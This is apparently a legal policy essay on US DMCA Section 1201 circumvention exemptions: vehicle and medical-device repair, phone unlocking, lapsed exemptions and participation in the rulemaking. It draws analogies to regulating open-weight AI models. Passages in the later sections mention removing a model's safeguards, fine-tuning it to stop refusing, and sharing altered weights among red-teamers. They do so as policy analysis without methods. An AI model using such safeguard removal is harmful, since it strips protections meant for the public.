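| Breaking another law, such as an EPA rule | Ends the protection | Protection is no defence to liability under that law |
| Starting date | After 12 months | No delay |

The main answer to the regulators was the condition that software changes comply with other laws. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office issues DMCA exemptions for automotive software, jailbreaking smart TVs* (2015) explains that the changes could not violate Transportation Department or EPA rules. Farmers could therefore break the software lock on a tractor to clear a fault, but if they broke it to disable the exhaust filter, they could face a copyright claim as well as a pollution claim.

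The 12-month delay, which security researchers also faced, was the only concession to the regulators that held up lawful repairs.

The other restrictions had little to do with safety. The Office excluded entertainment systems because breaking their locks might give people access to music or video they hadn't paid for. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, warned that carmakers could escape the exemption by merging their other systems with the entertainment system. It also complained that mechanics couldn't legally break the locks even with the owner's permission. The Office thought only Congress could extend the exemption to third parties such as mechanics, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Copyright Office Grants Exemption for Vehicle Modification* (2015).

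In the next round, the U.S. Copyright Office (2018) removed the wording that limited the exemption to owners and most of the exclusion for entertainment systems. It did not decide whether a paid mechanic might still violate the ban on circumvention services. The 2021 round extended the exemption to boats and relaxed the condition about complying with other laws, as it did for security researchers. In 2024 the Librarian added a separate exemption that lets owners retrieve and share the operating data their vehicles collect.

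### Did the exemption lead to illegal tampering?

In November 2020, the EPA's enforcement staff estimated that owners and repair shops had removed emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over roughly a decade, about 15% of the trucks originally built with those controls.

These figures can't show whether the exemption contributed to tampering. Nobody could use it until October 2016, when much of that decade had already passed, and EPA's estimate doesn't compare tampering before and after that date. No study appears to have made the comparison.

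The exemption may have had little effect. It has only ever covered lawful modification, so it never permitted anyone to disable a pollution filter. It also never covered the sale of circumvention tools, and many truck owners rely on products made by others to retune their engines. Copyright law would probably not have deterred someone willing to risk a penalty under the Clean Air Act.

The exemption could still have contributed to tampering indirectly. If more people learn to access engine software for legitimate repairs, more of them will know how to disable the emissions controls, and it becomes harder to tell whether someone broke a lock to make a repair or to tamper. EPA's warning about enforcement was therefore plausible, and the evidence is too thin to rule it out.

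The exemption did not stop the government from enforcing its pollution rules. EPA's *Air Enforcement Policy, Guidance and Publications* lists a policy on tampering and defeat devices issued in November 2020, four years after owners could start using the exemption. Savage (2025), an environmental lawyer who considered such prosecutions an overreach, told a House hearing that criminal prosecutions of small businesses and individuals had risen for tampering with on-board diagnostics, the systems that detect emissions faults. Prosecutors evidently didn't need copyright law to bring these cases.

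### A regulator that supported repair

When a hospital's MRI scanner breaks, a technician may need to get past a password to read its error logs or run its diagnostic software. Both manufacturers and independent service companies repair these machines, and in 2020 several of the independents petitioned for an exemption. Manufacturers warned that an exemption would let unregulated businesses service devices, weakening the devices' cybersecurity and endangering patients.

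The Office again asked the regulator, which for medical devices is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA replied in August 2021 and wrote again in 2024; both letters are in its *Proposed Renewal of 17 U.S.C. 1201 Exemption* (2024). FDA did not accept that letting people break locks solely for diagnosis, maintenance or repair would "necessarily and materially jeopardize" the safety of medical devices. It said independent repairers might even help to find security flaws.

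FDA relied partly on its 2018 study of device repair, which concluded that many manufacturers and independent companies did high-quality work, that hospitals depended on the independents, and that the evidence did not justify new rules for them. The two sides still argue over it. Frederick (2026), representing the manufacturers' association AdvaMed, told Rhode Island legislators that the study had found 40 deaths and 294 serious injuries from devices repaired by unauthorized third parties. Gordon-Byrne (2026), who campaigns for repair rights, had told Vermont legislators about two weeks earlier that only three of the 40 death reports could be associated with servicing. Two of those three concerned engineers killed while working on scanners. The figure of 40 deaths is therefore a poor measure of the risk to patients, though this doesn't prove that independent repair is safe.

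The FDA's support covered repair but not modifications that might significantly change a device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. Such changes could raise safety concerns that the agency's letters did not address, and could trigger other FDA requirements, including marketing authorization.

The Librarian granted the exemption in October 2021, with no waiting period. It follows FDA's distinction by defining repair as restoring a device to its original specifications or to any authorized changes to them. A technician may therefore break a lock to fix a heart monitor's alarm, but not to remove the alarm.

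### The manufacturers go to court

AdvaMed and the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance (MITA), another manufacturers' association, sued the Library of Congress in February 2022. According to MedTech Dive, they argued that the exemption would reduce the value of their software, and that they relied on the locks to protect their investments and sensitive patient information.

For two years the case was about whether they could sue at all. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts overturn unreasonable decisions by federal agencies, but the trial court ruled in March 2023 that the Library was part of Congress and therefore immune. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the ruling on 7 June 2024. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2024), the judges found they did not need to decide whether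 the Library was an agency, because Congress had made copyright regulations subject to the act either way. Since then, anyone with standing has been able to challenge an exemption in court as unreasonable.

The manufacturers' challenge then failed on its merits. The trial court ruled for the Library in July 2025, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed on 1 September 2026. In her opinion, which appears in LAW.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026), Judge Childs stressed that this was not an infringement case. The manufacturers had to show that the Librarian's decision was unlawful or unreasonable, which is harder than showing that a judge might have weighed fair use differently.

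The manufacturers argued that their software helps keep devices working and that repairers use it for the same purpose. They relied on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision which held that a commercial use is less likely to be fair if it serves much the same purpose as the original. Childs accepted the Librarian's view that the software's purpose was to operate a device, whereas repairers used it as a tool to repair a broken one. She also found that customers were paying for a technician's labour and expertise rather than for copies of the software.

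The difference between operating a machine and restoring it to operation is rather narrow, and another court might not accept it in an ordinary infringement case. But the manufacturers had made the Librarian's view easier to defend, because both associations had said during the 2024 round that the software's purpose was to operate the device or enable it to function. On appeal, they argued instead that its primary purpose was repair.

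The nature of the work was less contentious. Both sides agreed that the software was functional, which favors fair use.

The manufacturers objected that repairers copied entire programs. Childs replied that copying a whole work can be fair if a legitimate purpose requires it. The manufacturers had not explained why copying less would be enough to fix a device, and the Register had given little weight to the amount copied.

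The last factor was harm to the market. Independent repairers take business from manufacturers that also sell repairs, but Childs distinguished that loss from harm to the market for the software itself, which manufacturers sold with the machine. Repairers did not sell the software and were not allowed to keep copies for use on other devices. One of the associations had also told the Office that the software had "no independent market" apart from the devices.

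The manufacturers' best argument was that repair software was a separate product. If companies license diagnostic programs separately from the software that operates a scanner, an independent repairer may be using the diagnostic program for its intended purpose without paying. Childs found that the manufacturers had mentioned this distinction to the Office only vaguely and had provided no evidence for it, but she did not reject the argument as a matter of law.

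### Back for full review

The manufacturers soon had a chance to provide some. Comments on renewals for the tenth round were due on 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after the ruling. AdvaMed filed sworn declarations from device executives, according to Gayed's account of the notice of proposed rulemaking. AdvaMed argued that servicing software and maintenance documents were different works from the software that operates a device, that they were protected by different locks, and that manufacturers licensed and sold them separately.

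Philips and a coalition of entertainment trade associations also opposed renewal. On 28 October the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it would consider the exemption as if it were a new petition, because it had found the opposition meaningful. In the notice, which Gayed quotes, the Office wrote that the new evidence "may cast uncertainty" on the earlier record.

Philips, MITA and the American Consumer Institute opposed the same exemption in the previous round without preventing its streamlined renewal, according to Kerwin, a lawyer for independent repairers. The *Warhol* decision was new then, but the Register decided that it did not undermine her 2021 analysis. Kerwin also says the Register used FDA's views to answer the cybersecurity objection. So the safety argument failed in 2024, and the exemption went back to full review only after manufacturers produced new evidence about how they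 sell software.

That evidence bears most directly on two fair-use factors, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. If a diagnostic program exists to repair scanners, using it for repair is hardly a new purpose. Unlicensed use might also damage a real market if manufacturers sell licences for the program. But AdvaMed will have to explain how this fits with the earlier statement that no independent market existed. A few executives' declarations also may not describe every kind of device.

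The exemption remains in force until October 2027, but its supporters must now prove their case again. Trimedx, a repair company, has described a repair for which it couldn't get the software keys and had to choose between the manufacturer's high prices and leaving the device out of use. The Register could recommend the whole exemption again or refuse it. She could also keep it for operating software but drop the servicing materials. Technicians might then be able to open a device but not run the program that diagnoses it.

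### Leaving safety to safety law

In both disputes, the Office eventually treated safety as mainly a matter for safety law. It consulted the regulators and reminded users that other laws still applied, but it did not keep copyright's ban on circumvention in place to help enforce those laws. NTIA (2015) had urged this approach, arguing that the Office should not have to become expert in every policy field that opponents might raise. In its FAQ on the 2015 rule, the U.S. Copyright Office (2015) acknowledged that the ban affected many activities with little connection to copyright's core concerns, and it thought that broader policy problems needed legislation.

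This division of work makes sense when a competent regulator exists. EPA can decide which engine changes are dangerous and punish people who make them, regardless of who owns the copyright. A carmaker can use Section 1201 only where it has a copyright to enforce, and it may prefer suing a rival repair shop to suing a customer who pollutes. Section 1201 also gave Volkswagen the legal right to keep outsiders away from the software it was using to cheat on emissions tests.

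The approach also works for some AI. If a medical scanner contains a model, the FDA can judge whether a change makes the scanner unsafe. The Copyright Office could grant an exemption for repairing the scanner without deciding how accurate its model should be.

No US agency has comparable authority over what people do to their copies of a general-purpose model that anyone can download. Other laws may apply to a harmful change or use, but none is equivalent to the Clean Air Act's tampering ban. The vehicle exemption allows "lawful modification," which excludes disabling a truck's exhaust filter because the Clean Air Act makes that unlawful. Applied to a model, the same words would permit almost any change, including removing its safeguards, unless another law forbade it.

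FDA's distinction between repair and modification would be no easier to apply to open-weight models. It depends on a device having specifications that a manufacturer must meet and a regulator can enforce. A developer may publish a description of how its model should behave, but users have no general duty to keep their copies behaving that way. The hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters is deliberately changing the model's behaviour, so a repair-only exemption would exclude the hospital along with people who remove safeguards for harmful purposes.

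One could argue that copyright should fill the gap until legislators pass a safety law, since a copyright ban works immediately and legislation can take years. The statute gives this argument some support because its fifth factor lets the Librarian consider anything appropriate. The 2015 delay also shows that the Office will sometimes delay an exemption to accommodate regulators.

But the ban would protect the public very unevenly. Meta's licence forbids deliberately removing safety measures and DeepSeek's does not, so people's protection from a misused model would depend on which company made it. Companies could also waive the ban for customers they liked and enforce it against researchers who embarrassed them. And EPA was asking the Office to preserve a ban that covered actual locks, whereas for most open weights there is probably no circumvention ban to preserve.

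A delay like the one in 2015 would help only if somebody used the time. EPA and the Transportation Department already had staff, testing methods and enforcement powers, so a year gave them a chance to adapt. For downloaded models, a legislature would first have to decide which changes to ban and which agency should enforce the ban. It might do better to copy the Clean Air Act than Section 1201, because the Act bans tampering only with specified safeguards and lets people change the rest of the vehicle. Under a similar law for models, the hospital could fine-tune its model without asking permission, provided it left the protected safeguards working. Enforcement would still be harder than for trucks, because an inspector can examine a truck's exhaust but has no easy way to find an altered model on a private computer.

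## What happens when an exemption lapses or leaves out tools?

If a legislature copied Section 1201 for AI models, the exemptions would expire, and they would let people break a digital lock without letting anyone supply the tools to do it. Both limits have already been tested in the case of mobile phones.

### Unlocking a phone

Carriers often sell phones cheaply and lock the software so that the phones work only on their network. An owner who wants to switch carriers has to get past this lock, or "unlock" the phone. The Librarian first granted an exemption for unlocking in 2006, after a request from the Wireless Alliance and Robert Pinkerton that drew only one opposing comment.

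The Register found the first four statutory factors of little help because the carriers weren't using the locks to protect copyright, so she relied on the open-ended fifth factor. In the final rule (U.S. Copyright Office, 2006), she wrote that limiting customers' ability to switch had "nothing whatsoever to do with the interests protected by copyright". A developer who tried to defend a model's refusals under Section 1201 might meet the same objection, since refusals exist mainly to protect the public.

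The carriers might have opposed the request more effectively if they had objected in time. Their trade association, CTIA, and the prepaid phone company TracFone filed objections almost six months after the hearing. The head of NTIA urged the Register to consider them, but the Register refused because CTIA had known about the request since early that year and did not explain its delay.

TracFone had a particular reason to object. It sold phones below cost and made its money on airtime, so competitors were buying its phones in bulk, unlocking them and reselling them. TracFone sued several of them. Band explains in *Cell Phone Unlocking* (2013) that two federal courts in Florida ruled that the exemption did not protect these companies, because they unlocked phones to resell them rather than to connect to a network. The competitors asked the Office to extend the exemption to them in the next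 round. Instead, the 2010 rule limited the exemption to used phones and to people who owned the copy of the software on them.

### The lapse of 2013

In the 2012 round, CTIA argued that carriers now had generous unlocking policies and that customers could easily buy phones without locks. It also defended locking as a way for carriers to recover the discounts they gave on phones. The Register agreed that buyers of new phones had enough alternatives. NTIA disagreed, partly because it thought people who already owned a phone shouldn't have to buy another one to change carriers.

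The final rule, in the Federal Register (2012), ended the exemption for phones bought after 26 January 2013, 90 days after the rule took effect. The exemption still covered older phones because carriers were less likely to help their owners, but an owner first had to ask the carrier to unlock the phone and allow a reasonable time for a response.

Losing the exemption removed the explicit protection for unlocking new phones, so someone who unlocked one would have to rely on other arguments if a carrier sued. EFF pointed out that this didn't necessarily make unlocking illegal.

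The internet activist Sina Khanifar started a petition on the White House website that January, and 114,000 people signed it within 30 days, according to the White House's *Here's How Cell Phone Unlocking Became Legal* (2014). The administration agreed with the petitioners in March and called the rulemaking "a rigid and imperfect fit" for a telecommunications problem. Senator Ron Wyden proposed a permanent exception to the ban on circumvention. Senator Amy Klobuchar and two colleagues wanted the Federal Communications Commission to make carriers allow unlocking. The administration also worked with the commission and the carriers on voluntary agreements.

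Congress chose a more modest bill, the *Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act*, which President Obama signed on 1 August 2014. The act replaced the 2012 wording with the 2010 wording. It also let owners get help from another person or a carrier, and it extended that permission to any later exemption for wireless devices.

The Act did not change the Librarian's powers, so the restored exemption would last only until the next ruling in 2015, as RCR Wireless reported at the time. Trade agreements may help explain why Congress didn't make it permanent. Band had warned in 2013 that an agreement with South Korea limited permanent exceptions to a fixed list that did not include unlocking, though it allowed temporary ones granted through a process like the rulemaking.

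| Rule | Devices covered | Who could unlock them |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Mobile phones | Courts limited it to the person who would connect to a network |
| 2010 | Used phones | The owner of the copy of the software |
| 2012 | Phones acquired by 26 January 2013 | An individual consumer who owned the phone and the copy of the software |
| 2014 Act | Used phones | The owner, or a person or carrier acting at the owner's direction |
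| 2021 | All kinds of wireless device | As under the 2014 Act |

Buyers of new phones went about 18 months without an exemption for unlocking them, until Congress restored it in 2014. The exemption has lasted since then, and in 2021 the Register recommended extending it to every kind of wireless device because many share the same modem. But restoring it took a mass petition, the president's support and a unanimous vote in both chambers. People who test AI models for flaws would struggle to attract that much attention.

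### An exemption that nobody asked to keep

In 2021 the Librarian allowed people with physical disabilities to break the copy protection on PC games so they could play with other controllers or software. That exemption lapsed in October 2024. Game File's *A win for U.S. gamers with disabilities was just reversed* (2024) reports that nobody opposed keeping it and the Copyright Office supported it, but nobody had filed the short renewal form.

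This mistake was hard to correct because of the filing deadlines. Renewal petitions were due on 7 July 2023 and petitions for new exemptions on 25 August. The Office mentioned the missing petition in a footnote to its notice of 19 October, after both deadlines had passed, although the exemption remained in force for another year.

The U.S. Copyright Office had no policy reason to end the exemption. In the recommendation that left it out, the Office repeated its view that Congress should create a permanent exemption for accessibility. Weinberg notes in *Unbalanced Interests* that the Office has the authority to investigate facts itself but does not use it, so an exemption depends on outsiders to argue for it.

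Streamlined renewal is available only for exemptions granted in the previous round. Anyone who wanted to restore this one in 2026 therefore had to petition for it as a new exemption, prove the case in full, and wait until at least October 2027. By contrast, the exemption for 3D printers has continued because someone keeps petitioning to renew it. Weinberg appears to have been the only one who did so in the round that ended in 2021, according to the Federal Register, and he filed again in 2026.

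From 2000, an older exemption let people break the locks on filtering software's lists of blocked websites in order to criticize the lists' contents. When its supporters sought renewal in the 2006 round, they relied on the evidence from three years earlier and argued that the exemption had done no harm. The Register refused because they had not tried to show that anyone still needed it, and the exemption ended. Streamlined renewal now makes that outcome less likely, but someone still has to file for renewal.

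### Permission without the means

Jailbreaking a phone means altering its software to run applications the manufacturer hasn't approved. The Librarian first allowed it for smartphones in 2010. EFF sought renewal in 2012, explaining that Apple's App Store was the only authorized source of iPhone applications. Film and music companies worried about pirated applications, but the Register found no significant connection between jailbreaking and piracy. She also noted that smartphones had become more common since the first exemption, which made harm to their market seem unlikely.

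She refused to add tablets that year because the word could describe an e-book reader, a handheld games device or even a laptop. NTIA thought EFF had defined the category well enough. The exemption now covers tablets, along with smart televisions, voice assistants and routers. The delay came from the difficulty of defining the category rather than any evidence of harm. An exemption for "frontier models" or "chatbots" could have the same problem.

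Few phone owners could write a jailbreak themselves, so most who want one download a program that exploits a flaw in the phone's software. The exemption protects the owner who runs the program, but the programmer who published it is still subject to the tool bans. The programmer might rely on the statute's permanent permission for reverse engineering, but in 2012 the Register thought it was unclear whether that permission covered even the act of jailbreaking.

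Equipment repair has the same problem. In 2024 the Register recommended an exemption for repairing commercial food-preparation equipment used in shops and restaurants, but not the wider exemption for industrial equipment that petitioners wanted. Suppose a café owner's frozen-dessert machine stops with an error code that only the manufacturer's software can read. The owner is now allowed to break the lock to find the fault, but probably doesn't know how. A company that sold a device to do this would risk violating a tool ban. An owner who can write a program to do it would also be at risk, because the ban covers making tools as well as selling them. A court might be reluctant to punish an owner for making a tool solely to use the exemption, but the rulemaking can't guarantee that.

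This gap leaves most of the legal risk with the few people whose skills everyone else needs. Exemptions have still been of some use. In 2012, supporters told the Copyright Office that "huge numbers" of people had unlocked their phones under the earlier rules.

### How much help can an owner get?

The café owner might prefer to hire a technician, but the tool bans also cover services. The answer depends on the device.

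The 2014 Act expressly lets another person unlock a phone at the owner's direction, but only if the sole purpose is to let the owner or a family member connect to a network. That condition fits a repair kiosk better than a company that buys phones in bulk to resell, as TracFone's competitors did. The Act also doesn't mention unlocking software, so it doesn't expressly protect someone who publishes an unlocking program for the public.

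Patients won a similar change in the rulemaking itself. An exemption lets them access the data their medical devices produce, and in 2021 petitioners asked that authorized third parties be allowed to do this for them. The Register recommended new wording that allows circumvention "by or on behalf of a patient". A patient who can't decode a heart monitor's output can therefore ask someone who can, although the new wording doesn't waive the ban on selling circumvention services.

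The law on vehicle repair remains less certain, because in 2018 the Office left open whether a paid mechanic is providing an illegal service. Repair businesses seem to think the exemption helps them. When the exemption came up for renewal in the next round, the Auto Care Association told the Office that without it, vehicle locks would prevent its members from "lawfully assisting consumers".

The Office has urged Congress to adopt permanent exemptions for repair and accessibility, and its 2017 study also recommended letting the Librarian approve help from third parties acting at a user's direction. Permanent exemptions would have prevented the lapse that affected disabled players, but they would not solve the problem of tools unless Congress also changed the tool bans. The trade agreement that Band described could also complicate permanent exemptions.

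Letting a technician act for a customer is a smaller step than letting a programmer publish a tool, because the technician can ask who owns the machine and what is wrong with it, while the programmer can't control who downloads the tool. Congress accepted the more limited kind of help for phones, and it might accept the same compromise elsewhere more readily than it would accept published tools.

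### Publishing an altered model

This compromise would do little for open weights, because most people who want an altered model don't need to alter it themselves. Each locked phone has to be unlocked separately, even if the owner uses somebody else's program. With open weights, one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for thousands of others to download and run.

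Permission to make the change therefore matters much less than permission to distribute the result. The rulemaking cannot permit anyone to distribute a circumvention tool or an unlocked copyrighted work. An AI agency with the same limited power could let a red-teamer remove a model's safeguards for a test, but it could not decide whether the red-teamer may publish the altered weights.

That limit would be welcome if it affected only people who wanted to release models without safeguards. But suppose the legislature had banned any unapproved change to a model and the distribution of altered copies. The hospital that fine-tuned a model on its discharge letters might want to share the result with a smaller hospital nearby. An exemption for making changes would let each hospital do its own fine-tuning but would not let the first share its model with the second, even though sharing would be cheaper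 and probably no more dangerous.

Fine-tuning also blurs the difference between a tool and an altered work. Someone who fine-tunes a model to stop refusing requests can publish the changes as a small separate file, without the original model. The file does nothing by itself, but anyone who adds it to their own copy of the model gets the altered version. A legislature that banned tools but not altered models, or the reverse, would have to decide whether the file is a tool or an altered model.

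The exemption for studying large collections of films and texts comes closest to controlled sharing in the current rules. In 2024 the Register recommended letting researchers at other nonprofit colleges and universities use a collection that one institution had assembled, subject to security measures. A similar rule could let one red-teaming group give altered weights to another without releasing them to the public. The legislature would have to give its agency explicit power to approve such transfers, since an exemption for altering a model would not be enough.

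### Copies that outlast the permission

Expiry is supposed to limit the damage from a mistaken exemption, and it does this reasonably well for film clips. If the Librarian let the teachers' exemption lapse, teachers would have to stop decrypting discs, and the clips they had already made would probably do the studios little harm.

When an exemption lapses, the ban returns only for future circumvention. After the exemption for new phones ended in 2013, a phone that its owner had unlocked in 2011 still worked on other networks, and the owner had broken no law, because the exemption was in force at the time of the unlocking.

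Letting an exemption lapse might do little to control open weights, because people would keep the copies they had already made. If an agency let people publish altered versions of a model for three years, and in the second year criminals started using one to write malware, the agency could refuse to renew the exemption. But the altered model would still be on thousands of computers, and people could go on copying it privately. The refusal would mostly stop people who obey the law, including red-teamers who might have found out how the criminals were using the model. An agency worried about irreversible harm would need to examine a model before anyone published it, because it could not rely on correcting the decision three years later.

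Section 1201 bans the act of breaking a lock, so a hospital under a similar law could alter a model while an exemption was in force and keep using it after the exemption lapsed. But if the legislature also banned the use of altered models, an accidentally missed renewal petition could make the hospital's system for writing discharge letters unlawful. Such a law would need to protect existing users, as the 2012 rule did for people who already owned phones. It should also require the agency to warn users about a missing petition while there is still time to file one.

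## Who takes part, who decides and what does it cost?

The exemption for disabled players lapsed because nobody outside the government filed a form, and no official had the job of filing it. The whole rulemaking depends on volunteers. In *Unbalanced Interests* (April 2026), Michael Weinberg, who petitions to renew the exemption for 3D printers, tries to measure how much work these volunteers do. He counts the people and organizations that took part in the ninth round, which ended in 2024, and compares their effort with the number of lawsuits in which copyright owners used the ban.

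Weinberg has taken part in the rulemaking since the 2010 round, and his name is on his list of supporters, so he is not a neutral observer. But he publishes his lists of participants and lawsuits, which lets readers check most of his totals.

### Who took part in 2024?

Weinberg counts 96 participants, who submitted more than 1,000 pages of petitions and comments and attended three days of hearings. They dealt with 22 renewal petitions and nine requests for new exemptions. (He gets nine from the Copyright Office's seven classes because the Office split two of them in half.)

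| Type of participant | Supported exemptions | Opposed exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Academics and universities | 22 | 0 |
| Nonprofit and community groups | 21 | 1 |
| Companies | 9 | 3 |
| Individuals | 9 | 0 |
| Trade associations | 8 | 14 |
| Law clinics | 7 | 0 |
| Federal agencies | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **78** | **18** |
| With a direct financial stake | 16 | 16 |

Most of the supporters had no money at stake, while nearly all the opponents did. The supporters with a financial stake included companies that repair medical devices. One of the two opponents without a financial stake was Author Services, the literary agency for L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology. It was concerned about devices meant only for people with special training, and Scientologists use one called an E-meter.

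These totals are a poor measure of each side's strength. A single trade association may represent hundreds of companies, while Weinberg counts a law clinic and its client as two participants. His list also leaves out NTIA, FDA and the Justice Department's computer crime section, all of which wrote to the Office during the round. One chart in the web version of the study appears to be mislabeled. It shows 64 supporters and 32 opponents, but 64 is the number of participants without a financial stake and 32 is the number with one.

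People can also care about the result without making money from it. The supporters included Peter Henderson, the computer scientist who argued alongside Mark Lemley that AI licences are hard to enforce, and other academics who test AI systems. An exemption might have protected their research.

### Who does the work?

Many supporters couldn't have taken part without free lawyers. Seven clinics helped in 2024, six of them at law schools: Harvard, Stanford, Berkeley, UC Irvine, the University of Southern California and American University. The seventh, New Media Rights, filed on behalf of its clients in general. In a law-school clinic, students handle real cases under a professor's supervision. If a group can't pay a lawyer, its chances may depend on whether a clinic has the time and interest to take its case.

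Nobody knows how many hours the participants spent, because most of them don't keep track. In a later blog post, Weinberg put the total at probably more than 10,000, or about five people working full time for a year. The guess is based on the volume of paperwork and leaves out the time government staff spent reading it all.

The documentary makers' exemption shows how much work an exemption can take. Between 2010 and 2021, more than 70 companies, organizations and individuals filed over 1,200 pages about it. By 2024 nobody opposed its renewal, but two filmmakers' organizations and two clinics still spent time on the petitions.

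Weinberg estimates that there would have been 63 participants in 2024, instead of 96, if the Office had been able to renew unopposed exemptions on its own initiative. The Office would need Congress to confirm that it has this power.

### A petition without a petitioner

FloSports, a sports streaming company, petitioned in September 2020 for an exemption to record livestreamed sporting events. It answered the questions on the petition form, including which works it wanted to use, what locks protected them and why the use was lawful. When the Copyright Office asked for detailed evidence a few months later, FloSports filed nothing.

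The Free Software Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns against digital locks, submitted a supporting comment and gathered signatures from 111 people in the United States and 119 abroad. But in 2021 the Register found the description of the proposed class "insufficiently clear" and did not recommend an exemption.

Weinberg blames the structure of the process, because the Office has the power to investigate for itself and didn't use it. His example is imperfect because FloSports is a business and, as he acknowledges, may have been unwilling rather than unable to continue. It might have decided that the exemption wasn't worth a lawyer's time. But a small charity that ran out of money would have had the same result. A petitioner has to stay involved for more than a year and explain what the exemption should cover, even if it has 230 signatures.

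The same would be true of an AI process with this design. A large hospital could probably afford to petition for permission to fine-tune a model on its discharge letters, but a small one might have to hope that someone else petitioned. Developers who opposed a petition could pay lawyers to take part until the end.

### How often do copyright owners use the ban?

Weinberg searched legal databases for lawsuits with a claim under the ban on circumvention. He found 34 and considers 12 of them close to the law's original purpose:

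- Eight concerned engineering software that companies had allegedly used without a licence.
- Four concerned photographs, though the plaintiffs struggled to identify a lock. One relied on having disabled the right-click menu on its website.

Another six involved video games, mostly cheating software, and one involved retransmitting satellite television. The remaining 15 included a dispute between bakery websites and a prisoner's complaint about losing access to books he had written.

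All 12 central cases also included a claim for ordinary copyright infringement. The plaintiffs won two and settled eight confidentially, and two were ongoing when Weinberg finished. He found no case in which a plaintiff won on circumvention and lost on infringement, so he concludes that the ban adds little to what copyright owners already have.

The study's figures are inconsistent in several places. The main text says the count runs from October 2018 to October 2024, but the heading of the case list gives a start date of October 2021, and the blog post describes a three-year period. Twelve cases would average four a year over three years but two a year over six. The list contains 33 cases rather than 34 because it omits a suit against the dating service Tinder that the text mentions. It also includes one case filed in 2013 and one in November 2024, both outside either period.

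The study also gives two figures for the number of suits brought by Dassault Systèmes, a maker of design software that brought more of the central cases than anyone else. The figure is five in the introduction and six in the main text. Five is probably right, because the list shows five suits from Dassault, two from Cadence and one from Ansys, which add up to the eight software cases.

None of these errors changes the finding that such lawsuits were rare, but the count stopped in October 2024, just before AI gave companies new reasons to sue. Since then, record companies have brought circumvention claims over music generators, Reddit over scraped search results, and Microsoft over a hosted image generator. Anyone repeating the study today would probably find more cases in which the ban matters.

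### Can a ban work without lawsuits?

A law can change behaviour without anyone going to court. A company might pay for engineering software because its lawyers warned against cracking the copy protection, and no database would record that decision. Lawsuits could therefore be rare either because the ban is useless or because people obey it.

Weinberg relies on the same effect when he describes the ban's harms, pointing out that nobody can count the lawful uses it prevented. If the ban can discourage a professor whom nobody has sued, it can presumably discourage some infringers too.

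But the ban on circumvention probably affects these two groups differently. A company that copies software without a licence already risks a copyright judgment, which can be much larger than the damages for circumvention, so the ban probably changes little for it. A professor who wants to show a film clip has a good defence to infringement, so the ban may be the only law stopping them. This supports Weinberg's view that the ban burdens lawful users most, although his count of lawsuits can't prove it.

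He also weighs the burden of the exemption process against the benefit of the ban, though Congress could abolish the process and keep the ban. That would save thousands of hours, but professors would lose their exemptions. His argument therefore supports repealing or narrowing the ban much better than it supports ending the rulemaking alone.

### Does more evidence bring better results?

In *Catch 1201* (2006), Bill Herman and Oscar Gandy combined a legislative history with a systematic analysis of the record from the 2000 and 2003 rounds. They concluded that the process gave users little relief because the Register interpreted the law so strictly that most requests had no realistic chance. They also thought Congress had used the rulemaking to reduce the courts' role in deciding such questions.

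The 2003 round fits their account. Many individuals wrote to the Office that year, naming particular DVDs and albums they had bought and couldn't fully use, but the Register rejected all five requests about films on DVD. At the time, she would not define an exemption by its users or their purposes, so more examples of the same kind would not have helped.

The process has become more generous since then. The Librarian granted two exemptions in 2000, and by 2023 there were 39 to renew. Herman and Gandy's criticism therefore describes the current process less accurately, but it is still a good warning about how much depends on the official who interprets the test.

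In later rounds, evidence has helped most when it addressed a specific part of that test. The college librarians and the security researchers won wider exemptions by giving examples of work the ban prevented. The AI researchers of 2024 offered an open letter that didn't connect their difficulties to Section 1201, and they lost.

The process favors people who know it well. An experienced lawyer knows that one well-documented case of an abandoned project is more persuasive than many signatures. Clinics may also choose the strongest cases, so their success doesn't show that a weaker petition would have won with their help.

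### The case for the current system

Weinberg would prefer Congress to repeal the ban on circumvention or apply it only to people who infringe copyright. If Congress keeps the present system, he suggests simpler renewals and public money for the groups that represent users.

The Copyright Office defended the basic design in its 2017 study. It agreed that it could look for facts itself, but it expected most of the evidence to keep coming from supporters because they are "usually in the best position to provide it." This is often true. A film professor, for example, knows better than a government lawyer whether a screen recording is good enough for class. It's less true when the people affected don't know the process exists, as Weinberg says of many patients with implanted medical devices.

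The Office also sees itself as balancing the interests of users and copyright owners, rather than as an advocate for the public. An official who wrote a petition and then ruled on it would struggle to appear fair to the other side. A separate public advocate or funding for petitioners could solve that problem.

Copyright owners argue that digital locks make it safe to offer films and music in more ways. For example, a studio can rent out a film cheaply for one evening only if customers can't keep it. This is the best argument against limiting the ban on breaking locks to people who infringe copyright. Someone who breaks into a streaming service to watch a film may not make an infringing copy, so the narrower ban might not cover them. The Copyright Office rejected such a limit in 2017 partly for this reason.

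One of Weinberg's cases gives the owners some support. DISH Network sued a man for allegedly retransmitting its satellite broadcasts but made no copyright claim, presumably because it only licensed the programs. The ban gave DISH a claim that ordinary copyright law did not. However, DISH's first two claims were under federal communications law, so it didn't depend on the ban either.

Weinberg thinks the process survives because it is one of the few places outside a courtroom where people can argue about the limits of copyright and get a decision. Neither side counts this benefit. Even a failed petition can be useful in this way, as one was when it drew out the Register's views on jailbreak prompts.

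### Is an exemption a licence to speak?

Matthew Green, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, objected to having to ask for an exemption at all. He and Andrew Huang, an engineer who wanted to sell a device for editing high-definition video, sued the Justice Department in 2016 with EFF's help. They argued that people often need to break a lock to say something, whether in a documentary or a paper about a security flaw, and that the rulemaking therefore worked like a licence to speak. US courts are very suspicious of laws that require official permission before publication, especially when officials have wide discretion.

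A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in August 2024. Judge Pillard compared the ban to a law against trespass and did not accept that the rulemaking was a system for censoring speech. Green and Huang had also challenged the law as a whole, so they had to show that its unconstitutional applications were substantial in number compared with its legitimate ones, and they had not done so.

Under the ruling, someone can still argue that the ban is unconstitutional in a particular case. Green has continued to use the process he challenged, and Weinberg lists him as a supporter of exemptions in 2024.

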